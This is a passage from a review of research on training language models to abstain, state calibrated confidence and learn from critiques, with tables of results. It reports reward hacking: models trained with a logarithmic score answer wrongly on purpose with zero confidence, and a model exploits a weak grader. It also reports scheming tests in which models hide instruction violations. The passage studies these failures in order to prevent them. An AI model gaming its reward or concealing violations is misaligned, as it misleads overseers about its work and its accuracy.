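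| 2 right, 2 abstained, 4 wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 3 abstained, 5 wrong | 0 | 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 8 abstained | 0 | none | 0 | none |

Accuracy-only rewards give abstaining the same score as a fabrication, so training discourages abstaining whenever another answer in the group is right and never encourages it. Under the three-way scheme, training discourages "I don't know" on questions the model usually gets right and encourages it on questions the model gets wrong. Nobody has to label questions as known or unknown in advance, and because each group comes from the current model, the feedback doesn't go out of date as the labels in an "I don't know" dataset do.

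### The cost of rewarding only right answers

Many developers use accuracy-only rewards to improve reasoning in maths and programming. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this affects abstention. They trained four small Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, then tested them on questions with no answer, which were either maths problems missing a necessary number or factual questions such as where all aliens live. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

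The models seldom abstained before training, and did so even less afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable maths problems before training and 8% after. Across the four models and three test sets, the rate after training was 16% in one case and below 10% in the rest. Shi and colleagues call this drop the hallucination tax. They trained the models with PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, so the harm isn't limited to GRPO.

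They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by altering real problems, such as by deleting a key fact. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable problems in the same test set and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. The smallest model hardly improved on maths. On solvable problems, accuracy usually fell by 5 percentage points or less, but on one set of 40 competition problems, three of the four models lost 7 to 10 points.

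The repair was narrower than the abstention rates suggest, because training rewarded the model for recognising that a question has no answer, not for recognising that it didn't know the answer. On solvable problems, "I don't know" still earned zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that couldn't solve one could only gain by guessing. All the solvable test problems were mathematical, so the experiment can't show whether a model that declines 99% of unanswerable factual questions also declines ordinary factual questions it could have answered.

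### Giving abstention its own mark

In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the reward depend on what the model could answer. Their method, *reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback* (RLKF), keeps the reward model of RLHF but replaces the human comparisons with automatic ones. The model answers each arithmetic question several times, and a calculator checks the results. If every answer is right, the method ranks a right answer above a refusal in the training data. If only some are right, it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, and if none is right, it ranks a refusal above a wrong answer.

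The starting model, Llama 2 Chat 7B, got 36% of the arithmetic questions right and 59% wrong. After RLKF it got 32% right and 12% wrong, and the share of right answers among its attempts rose from 38% to 73%. Directly using rewards of 1, 0 and −1 worked less well, with 28% right and 32% wrong.

The researchers also trained the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without using the answer key. They preferred an answer to a refusal if more than half of the model's samples agreed, and otherwise preferred the refusal. Wrong answers fell from 74% to 40% and right answers from 25% to 17%, but the share of attempts that were right rose only from 25% to 30%. Trained on its own agreement, the model learned to answer less often without becoming much better at choosing what to answer. Xu and colleagues state that RLKF teaches a model to decline questions and does not teach it to solve them.

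*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with the three-way scheme. It tested the scheme on four sets of factual questions, which models answered either from memory or with retrieved documents that may contain the answer. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages of all questions.

| | From memory: right | Wrong | Abstained | With documents: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
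| No further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| GRPO, accuracy only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| RLKF | 24.9 | 34.7 | 40.4 | 37.0 | 35.4 | 27.6 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

When the model answered from memory, TruthRL cut wrong answers by 33 points and right answers by only 1, while abstentions rose by 34. The model fabricated much less because it answered less, and the answers it withheld were mostly ones it would have got wrong. When it was given documents, right answers also rose by 7 points, so the training improved its use of the evidence too. Accuracy-only training produced more right answers in both settings, by 6 points from memory and 8 with documents, but also many more wrong ones.

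Caution reduced the share of right answers more in a second model, Qwen2.5 7B. When answering from memory, it went from 23% right and 61% wrong to 19% right and 13% wrong. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, it abstained 91% of the time and got 4% right and 5% wrong. Without the training, it had got only 8% right and 77% wrong.

TruthRL always gives 0 for abstaining. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied that mark while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If abstaining scores r, answering has the higher expected mark only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r) ÷ 2. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added to the four options. The results are the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and abstained on.

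| Mark for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With a mark of −0.5 for abstaining, a model can't score better by abstaining than by guessing, because even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Neither model abstained at that mark. At +0.3, Qwen made far fewer errors, while Granite stopped answering. A modest mark doesn't guarantee a good result either. Before training, Qwen got 65% right and 27% wrong when it had the option to abstain. Training with a mark of 0 left its error rate the same and lowered its share of right answers by almost 10 points. The test set had only about 100 questions, so any of these figures could be off by as much as 10 points.

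On open-ended maths problems, the reward for abstaining had no effect. Granite had abstained on only 0.03% of them before training, so its groups of answers almost never contained an "I don't know" to reward. Its accuracy still rose from 46% to 66%, and its errors fell from 54% to 34%, because it solved more problems.

Jha and colleagues tried to get around this by first fine-tuning Granite on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. They present this as halving the original model's errors while losing about 10 points of accuracy. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, though, the share of right answers fell by 31 points and the share of wrong answers by only 8. This may be partly because, as Kang and colleagues found, random "I don't know" labels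 don't teach a model when to abstain.

### When a model stops answering

Granite has the opposite problem of always answering "I don't know". If all eight answers to a question are "I don't know", their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Even if the model would have answered correctly, training can't reward it for doing so, because it never attempts an answer.

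Making the mark for abstaining more precise doesn't remove this problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, set the mark separately for each question, using the other answers in the group. "I don't know" earns about +0.48 if five other attempts are all wrong and about −0.48 if all five are right. But when the whole group abstains, there are no attempts to learn from, and they acknowledge that the group then provides no reward signal.

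Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can reach that state and why the usual safeguard doesn't prevent it. They treat the decision to answer as a gate. Let p be the probability that the model answers, and let v be the log-odds of answering, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). If v₀ is the starting value of v, training changes v in proportion to

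p × (1 − p) × [expected marks for answering − β × (v − v₀)]

The first term in the brackets is the training signal from the marks. The second is the drift penalty, with strength β as in RLHF, which pulls v back towards v₀. Both are multiplied by p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. As the answer rate approaches zero, both the training signal and the pull back towards answering therefore become very weak.

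Penalising wrong answers need not silence a model on questions it knows. Che and colleagues prove that if training could adjust the tendency to answer for each question separately, the model would settle close to the correct threshold. But in a real model, many questions share the same internal machinery. If answering everything loses marks on average, training lowers the general tendency to answer, on easy questions as well as hard ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so a developer watching the training curve would see steady improvement.

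The researchers tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering every question lost marks overall. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

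In a control run, the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. This is good evidence that penalties on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-weight model also collapsed within ten steps and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 more before it recovered, though the researchers ran that experiment only once. In both cases, they restricted the model's first token to a choice between answering and refusing. They have not tested refusals in free text, where the collapse might look different.

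Jha and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When Granite had to answer every medical question, it was right 46.8% of the time and averaged −0.06 marks per question. Answering therefore scored better than abstaining when abstaining earned −0.25, but worse when it earned 0 or +0.3. Granite abstained on most or all questions only in those last two cases. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time and averaged +0.35, more than it could earn by abstaining under any of the schemes, and it never abstained on most or all questions.

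GRPO can also cancel out a larger penalty, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of responses. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and the other is wrong. The wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A lone right answer gets +2.65. Once answers become this rare, training behaves as if the penalty were 1 and the confidence threshold 50%, whatever the developer chose. A developer who wanted 90% confidence would then be training the model to answer questions it gets right only 60% of the time.

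To explain why TruthRL did not collapse, Che and colleagues point out that its penalty is already 1, so the cancellation changes nothing, and that answering may well have earned marks on average on its training data. Wei and colleagues' test results only partly support the second point. On CRAG, one of their four test sets, the untrained Llama model got more questions right than wrong when given documents, but slightly more wrong than right from memory. Training did not stop it from answering in either case, so a negative average does not guarantee collapse, though it makes it possible.

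As a fix, Che and colleagues propose removing "I don't know" from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence in each answer. It earns marks for being right and, separately, for a confidence close to its true chance of being right. After training, the developer picks a threshold and replaces any answer whose confidence falls below it with "I don't know". The model therefore gets feedback on its confidence for every question during training.

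With this method, the share of questions that the smaller model would answer at the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and the larger model's share reached 98%. A probe measured confidence from the models' activations, and it is unknown whether the method works as well for confidence that a model states in words.

### Letting the user set the threshold

A fixed penalty trains a model to use a single confidence threshold for answering. TruthRL's penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, which may suit a pub quiz but not a question about a drug dose. A developer who wanted 90% would have to train another model. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, tried to train one model for every threshold by applying the idea of an open rubric to training. The user states a target p, such as 0.9, and the model should answer only if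 its chance of being right is higher than p.

An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a random target p in each prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to p ÷ (1 − p). Models trained this way behaved almost identically at every target. He and colleagues trace the failure to the same division by the standard deviation. In a group with three abstentions and five wrong answers, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong answer −0.77 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, so the training signal is the same at both targets. Only groups with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference, and such groups were rare.

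They therefore subtract the group's average but don't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, a few groups with high targets can dominate training, because the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 at a target of 0.9 and 99 at a target of 0.99. They therefore multiply all the rewards for a target p by (1 − p)^b. The factor is the same for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it doesn't move the threshold. They raise b from 0 to 1 during training, which makes the targets easy to tell apart at first and keeps the updates stable later. By the end, a right answer earns 1 − p and a wrong one loses p.

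Two Qwen3 models were trained on maths problems and on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstentions increased from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. When it had to answer everything, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only for accuracy. As with TruthRL when it answered from memory, the gain came from choosing better when to answer.

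Raising the target removed wrong answers much faster than right ones on difficult competition maths, but the method did badly on obscure facts, where fabrication is most common. He and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell short of the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. A model that always answered wrongly would fall short by 45 percentage points. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the 4-billion-weight model fell short by 38 points and a 30-billion-weight model by 37. On AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge, the shortfalls were 26 and 21 points.

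He and colleagues suggest that such errors often come from missing facts, leaving few questions the model can answer and so few to separate from the rest. But a model that lacks most of the facts could meet its targets by abstaining on most questions. The two models averaged below zero on both factual benchmarks, so they would have scored better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

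## Training a model to state how sure it is

A model that replies "I don't know" doesn't show whether it had a 5% or a 45% chance of being right. If it gives its best answer with a probability, users can decide whether to rely on it. If a model is 70% sure of the year a bridge opened, someone playing a quiz would use that answer, while someone engraving a plaque would look it up. Neither has to put a confidence threshold in the prompt, as users of He and colleagues' models must. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) add in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* that a refusal leaves the user without any plausible answer. A doctor who reads that condition A is 60% likely and that B and C are also possible at least knows what to test for.

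Without special training, the probabilities a model states are usually inaccurate. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion weights report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. Experts can't easily write training examples with the correct percentages, because nobody can observe an answer's true chance of being right. Reinforcement learning requires only a record of which answers were right and a reward that is highest when the model states its confidence honestly.

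### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose such a reward. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. An automatic grader then sets c to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

The first term gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. At 80% confidence, a correct answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64.

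Let p be the answer's true chance of being right. The model earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² otherwise, so its expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when q = p, whatever the value of p, which makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*. A model that states q = p gets an average reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gets 0.49 on average, while stating 100% gets 0.40 and stating 50% gets 0.45. An answer with a 20% chance of being right would get at most 0.04 on average.

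The RLCR reward can also be derived from an exam that lets the model answer or abstain. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining earns 0, so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above the threshold t. The model states its confidence, q, then the examiner picks t at random between 0 and 1 and counts the answer only if q is above t. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one loses q²/2. Doubling these amounts gives the RLCR rewards. A model that states 70% is in effect choosing to answer at every threshold below 70% and abstain at every threshold above it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that every reward that encourages both honesty and accuracy is a weighted average of such exams, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

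### Why a logarithmic score can reward wrong answers

The reward for being right is essential. With the Brier score alone, a model that honestly reports 70% confidence in an answer is penalized 0.21 on average, while one that deliberately answers wrong and reports 0% confidence is not penalized at all. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only this penalty, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

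Some scoring rules have this fault even with the payment. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Suppose the model's best answer has a 20% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer and honestly states 20%, its expected reward is

0.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.20 − 0.32 − 0.18 = −0.30

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0, so the model would score higher by writing nonsense. This is true whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. In this example, RLCR would give the honest answer 0.04 and the nonsense 0.

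A larger reward for being right lowers the 65% threshold but never removes the problem. At a stated confidence of q, the logarithmic score penalizes a right answer by ln((1 − q) ÷ q) more than a wrong one, and this difference grows without limit as q approaches zero. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds the reward of 1 that RLCR gives for a right answer.

### RLCR's results

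Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two passages. The model received eight passages per question. The researchers left out one of the two required passages for a third of the questions and both for another third. The model reasoned in writing, gave an answer, analysed what might be wrong with it and stated its confidence. A program checked the answer against the correct one, so no person graded the answers.

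They measured the result by *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The test questions from HotpotQA included both key passages. Six other datasets covered trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
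|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained for accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

*Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, MIT EECS's account of the research, reports that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90%, which matches the fall from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA. On the six datasets the model had not trained on, the error fell by about half, and the remaining gap of 21 percentage points is large for anyone relying on the model's stated confidence.

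RLCR changed accuracy little, and the model still answered every question, so it made about as many false statements as the model trained only for accuracy. However, its stated confidence was a more useful warning that a statement might be false. Stated confidence can also help the model choose an answer. When the model answered a question several times, a vote weighted by stated confidence was right more often than a simple majority vote.

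Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the accuracy-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. A model trained with half a point for abstaining had an error of 0.31 when it had to answer and state its confidence, so learning when to abstain evidently taught it little about how confident to be.

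The results were less favourable in maths. Models trained for accuracy alone and models trained with RLCR both solved about 73% of problems, and RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate confidence model reached the same 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). The benefit varied between models. On HotpotQA, RLCR cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error only from 0.36 to 0.23.

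### Training only the confidence

Another way to stop a model from answering wrongly on purpose is to leave its answers out of the training. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer a trivia question, kept that answer unchanged, and then had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Because the reward applied only to the rating, they could safely use a logarithmic score, with limits that kept the penalty finite when a rating of 0 or 10 was wrong.

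Before training, most ratings were 8 or higher, although the model was right only 63% of the time. Training lowered the calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe on the model's activations had a similar calibration error (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.82). Agreement among repeated answers also had an AUROC of 0.82. It required several answers to each question, whereas the trained model needed only a few extra tokens.

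Damani and colleagues got better results by training the answers and the confidence together, as RLCR does, than by training them separately. For the comparison, they adapted the separate approach to their own setting, using the Brier score and starting from the accuracy-only model. Accuracy on HotpotQA was the same for both methods, but on the other datasets it was 52.8% with separate training and 56.2% with RLCR. The calibration error with separate training was 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 on the other datasets, compared with 0.03 and 0.21 for RLCR. They suggest that the accuracy-only model may be a poor starting point, so their comparison doesn't show that separate training is generally worse.

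### Whether models exploit a faulty reward

The logarithmic score's flaw matters only if models learn to exploit it. Damani and colleagues found that a model did so in an artificial task, where it had to predict which of five options would be drawn next after seeing at most five earlier draws. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, while the RLCR model gave valid answers and was right 34% of the time. But when they trained on HotpotQA with the logarithmic score, accuracy was 59.5%, only slightly below RLCR's 62.1%. They concluded that models might not exploit the flaw on many real datasets.

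*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, published in July 2026, found that they can. The researchers trained three small models with different rewards and compared accuracy by difficulty. The table shows the percentage of right answers for one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B. Each reward in it includes 1 point for a right answer.

| Added to the point for a right answer | HotpotQA with passages removed: easy | Medium | Hard | Ordinary HotpotQA | DeepMath, easy |
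|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 65.7 | 53.1 |
| Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
| Brier score, double weight | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 65.1 | 0.0 |
| Logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 |
| Logarithmic score, 0.19 weight | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 65.4 | 53.3 |

On ordinary HotpotQA, the logarithmic score lowered performance by only one point, close to what Damani and colleagues had found. The drop was larger on the other datasets. When passages were removed, the proportional drop was largest on the hardest questions, which the model was least likely to get right anyway. Some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues had also trained on questions with missing passages, but their HotpotQA test always included both key passages, which may have hidden part of the effect. Their model was also more than twice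 as large.

The weights in the table explain the other results. When the Brier score is doubled, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward on average than the best answer whenever the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct. When the logarithmic score is weighted at 0.19, a deliberately wrong answer has no such advantage as long as the best answer has at least about a 0.5% chance.

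Developers can also choose which kind of error to penalise more. With RLCR, stating a confidence 20 points too high or too low lowers the reward by 0.04 on average. Other safe rewards penalise one error more than the other, and the confidence of models trained with them generally leaned towards the error penalised less. The developer of a medical model might prefer a reward that is harsher on overconfidence. But the harshest of these lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it gives the model no reason to answer wrongly.

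### Confidence in long answers

A single percentage is little use for a biography with ten claims, because the date of birth may be certain while the list of awards is a guess. Band and colleagues judge such a text by what a reader can predict from it. If a paragraph says that an album is probably by the band Alt-J and possibly by Blur, a reader asked who made the album should give Alt-J a high probability and Blur a low one. Paragraphs like this are well calibrated if readers' forecasts from them come true as often as the readers expect. Under this definition, a phrase like "fairly sure" stands for whatever probability readers take it to mean.

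Researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another language model summarised them into one. The summary stated each claim with a confidence based on how many of the paragraphs contained it, and fine-tuning then taught Llama to write such summaries directly. The second stage used reinforcement learning. An automatic reader used each new paragraph to estimate the probability of each possible answer to a trivia question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave the correct answer. The logarithmic score doesn't encourage nonsense in this case, because a paragraph that leaves out the correct answer gets the worst score.

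In the tests, people and a language model were told to ignore what they already knew and make forecasts from the paragraphs. Both made better-calibrated forecasts from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of a model trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. The advantage extended to science and biomedical questions when the language model was the reader. The trained model's calibration was also comparable to GPT-4's, although it had far less factual knowledge.

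The model also learned to express doubt in biographies, which had not been part of its training. In one about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, it gave a 50% likelihood that he had designed cars for "teams like Williams, Benetton, and Lotus." A reader can't tell which of the three teams is doubtful. Band and colleagues found that a larger share of the claims in its biographies were true, but attribute some of their models' improvement to less precise claims.

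### What the stated number reflects

When a model says it is 70% sure, the number may come from a computation about that particular answer or from a tendency to say 70% for questions of that type. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by altering activations and blocking the flow of information between parts of the text. They found that the model gathers information about its confidence from the answer tokens, stores it just after the answer and retrieves it when stating a number. The stored information explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities could not. The number therefore depends on the particular answer, but it may still be inaccurate.

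Other research suggests a weaker connection between a model's stated confidence and its internal signals of how likely it is to be right. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports evidence that models imitate the way people in the training text express confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the tone of a prompt can raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's internal probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a study by Miao and Ungar in which the activations that track accuracy and those that track stated confidence pointed in unrelated directions.

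These findings are compatible if a model has some information about whether it is right but makes little use of it when stating its confidence. Training could then teach the model to use that information. The results of Bani-Harouni and colleagues fit this explanation, because stated confidence became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones while accuracy stayed the same.

Damani and colleagues provide some evidence that RLCR teaches a model to do more than set its confidence by the type of question. When their model solved the same question 16 times, its confidence varied more than when it reassessed one fixed solution 16 times. Its confidence therefore depended partly on the solution, though it might have been responding to a superficial feature such as length. A stricter test would be to compare two models with different knowledge, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK).

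### New topics and hidden groups

Confidence training transfers unevenly to new topics. After the trivia training in *Rewarding Doubt*, the calibration error on medical exam questions fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the error barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29, although the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. On datasets new to the RLCR model, when repeated attempts at a question produced different answers, the model's confidences in them often added up to more than 100%, even though only one answer could be right.

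Good calibration on average can also hide large errors. Suppose a model is asked equal numbers of questions about capital cities and minor writers, and gets 90% of the first and 30% of the second right. If it always states 60% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but it is 30 points underconfident about capitals and 30 points overconfident about writers. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, the accuracy-only model stated 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset, and it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because about 90% of its answers there were right.

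The RLCR reward favours separating such groups. In the invented example, a model that always states 60% would receive an average reward of 0.36 per question, while one that states 90% for capitals and 30% for writers would receive 0.45. But the model can learn to do this only if it can tell the two kinds of question apart and the training data include both.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a related method that rewards a model for reporting its own failures. A version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers the user, then receives an instruction to write a "confession", a report that lists what the answer should have done, assesses whether it did so and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model grades the confession only for honesty, and that grade does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized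 for admitting a fault.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without making the lengths match, but its confession reported that it had not met the requirement. OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader, which the model learned to exploit in its answers. Its confessions still became more accurate, apparently because reporting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the separate reward for confessions.

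Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show what share of violations the model failed to admit. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to admit 22% of those violations. The tests covered scheming and other misbehaviour as well as hallucination, so the average doesn't measure factual errors.

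According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Many fabrications are mistakes the model doesn't notice. A model may admit that it guessed a title if it has some signal that it was guessing, but it can't report a false belief it has no means of detecting. The grader may not detect it either, since OpenAI's method doesn't require labels showing what the model got wrong.

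## Written corrections

A teacher who knows what a model got wrong can write a correction that shows where the error is, why it is an error and what the right answer would be, whereas a mark shows only that the answer was wrong.

When a model guesses at a fact it never learned, a written correction gives it much more information than a mark of right or wrong. For a guessed birthday, the mark carries about 0.03 bits on average, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The right date carries 8.5 bits, though only about that one person.

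An explanation can correct more than one answer. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) gives the example of a system that says a magnet can pick up a penny because metals are magnetic. A teacher who replies that magnets don't attract copper corrects a premise that would also lead to wrong answers about copper pans. Written corrections should therefore help most when many errors share a cause, and least with unrelated facts such as birthdays.

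### Training on the revised answer

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) turned critiques into training examples. They had an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 summarise Reddit posts and hired experienced annotators to describe the most important shortcoming of each summary, such as an omission or a factual error. The same model then received the post, its summary and the critique, and wrote five revised summaries. The researchers asked the model whether each revision was an improvement and kept the one with the highest probability of "Yes", averaged over five wordings of the question. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the chosen revisions from the posts alone.

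Crowd workers judged that the chosen revision dealt with the main point of the critique in 57% of cases, compared with 31% when the model revised its summary without seeing the critique. The critiques helped, but at that rate about two in five training examples would still contain the fault the annotator had pointed out.

Summaries from GPT-3 trained on 5,000 revisions beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons. Training on the same number of human-written summaries gave 28.9%, and training on the original, uncorrected summaries gave 27.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the lead over training on human-written summaries could be due to chance. If the lead is real, it may be because the revisions were easier to learn. They were more predictable to GPT-3 than the human-written summaries, even though the human-written ones were better.

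The critiques worked well alongside ordinary ratings. When the trained model wrote 64 summaries of a post and a reward model picked the best, people preferred that summary to a human-written one about half the time.

A model must be able to follow a critique before it can learn from one. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking models to remove certain offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest GPT-3 model did this exactly in 38.5% of cases, a model with 6.7 billion weights in 8.2%, and the smaller ones in less than 2%. Small models have since improved a great deal, and later experiments use models with about 8 billion weights as students.

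The judges compared the overall quality of the summaries, so these results don't show how many false statements the training removed. Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) looked specifically at factual errors in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*. People explained what was wrong with a summary, wrote instructions for correcting it and produced an edited version. Models fine-tuned on this material wrote summaries that agreed better with the source documents.

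In both studies, the model had the source text, so it could correct an error without learning new facts. If a critique supplies a fact the model lacks, the revision will contain that fact, and training on the revision carries the risk that Gekhman and colleagues found with unfamiliar examples.

### Learning to do without the critique

Scheurer and colleagues train the model to imitate each chosen revision, whether or not it is right. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, also score the revisions. A student model answers a question, a teacher writes a critique, and the student tries again with the critique in view. A program or another model scores both attempts. Users constantly write such critiques to chatbots, but in these experiments the teacher was a large language model, Qwen3-235B, and the student was the much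 smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

Rewarding both attempts with ordinary reinforcement learning mainly teaches the student to use critiques. That is little help to a user who wants a good answer the first time. Song and colleagues therefore use *self-distillation*, which trains a model to produce unaided what it produced with extra information. They take the second attempt and change its probability as a reply to the original question, without the critique. The size and direction of the change depend on

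weight = score of the second attempt − average score of the first attempts

Suppose that two of eight first attempts are right, and that every second attempt is right. GRPO would subtract the average score of the second attempts, which is 1, so every weight would be zero and the student would learn nothing. Subtracting the average score of the first attempts instead gives each right answer a weight of 0.75. That weight reaches zero only when every first attempt is right and the student no longer needs the critique. A wrong second attempt would get −0.25, so if a bad critique leads the student to a wrong answer, training makes that answer less likely.

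Strictly speaking, training should also correct for the fact that the student could see the critique when it wrote the second attempts. In practice, this correction made training unstable, and leaving it out gave better results.

Song and colleagues also tried a method in which the student learns to predict the critique from the question and its own attempt. Training applies the same penalty as in pretraining to the tokens of the critique. The student learns from this even when all its attempts fail and reinforcement learning has no successes to reward.

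The table shows the percentage of right answers on the first attempt, with no critique. The maths models were trained on a separate set of competition problems.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with a critique | Self-distillation | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
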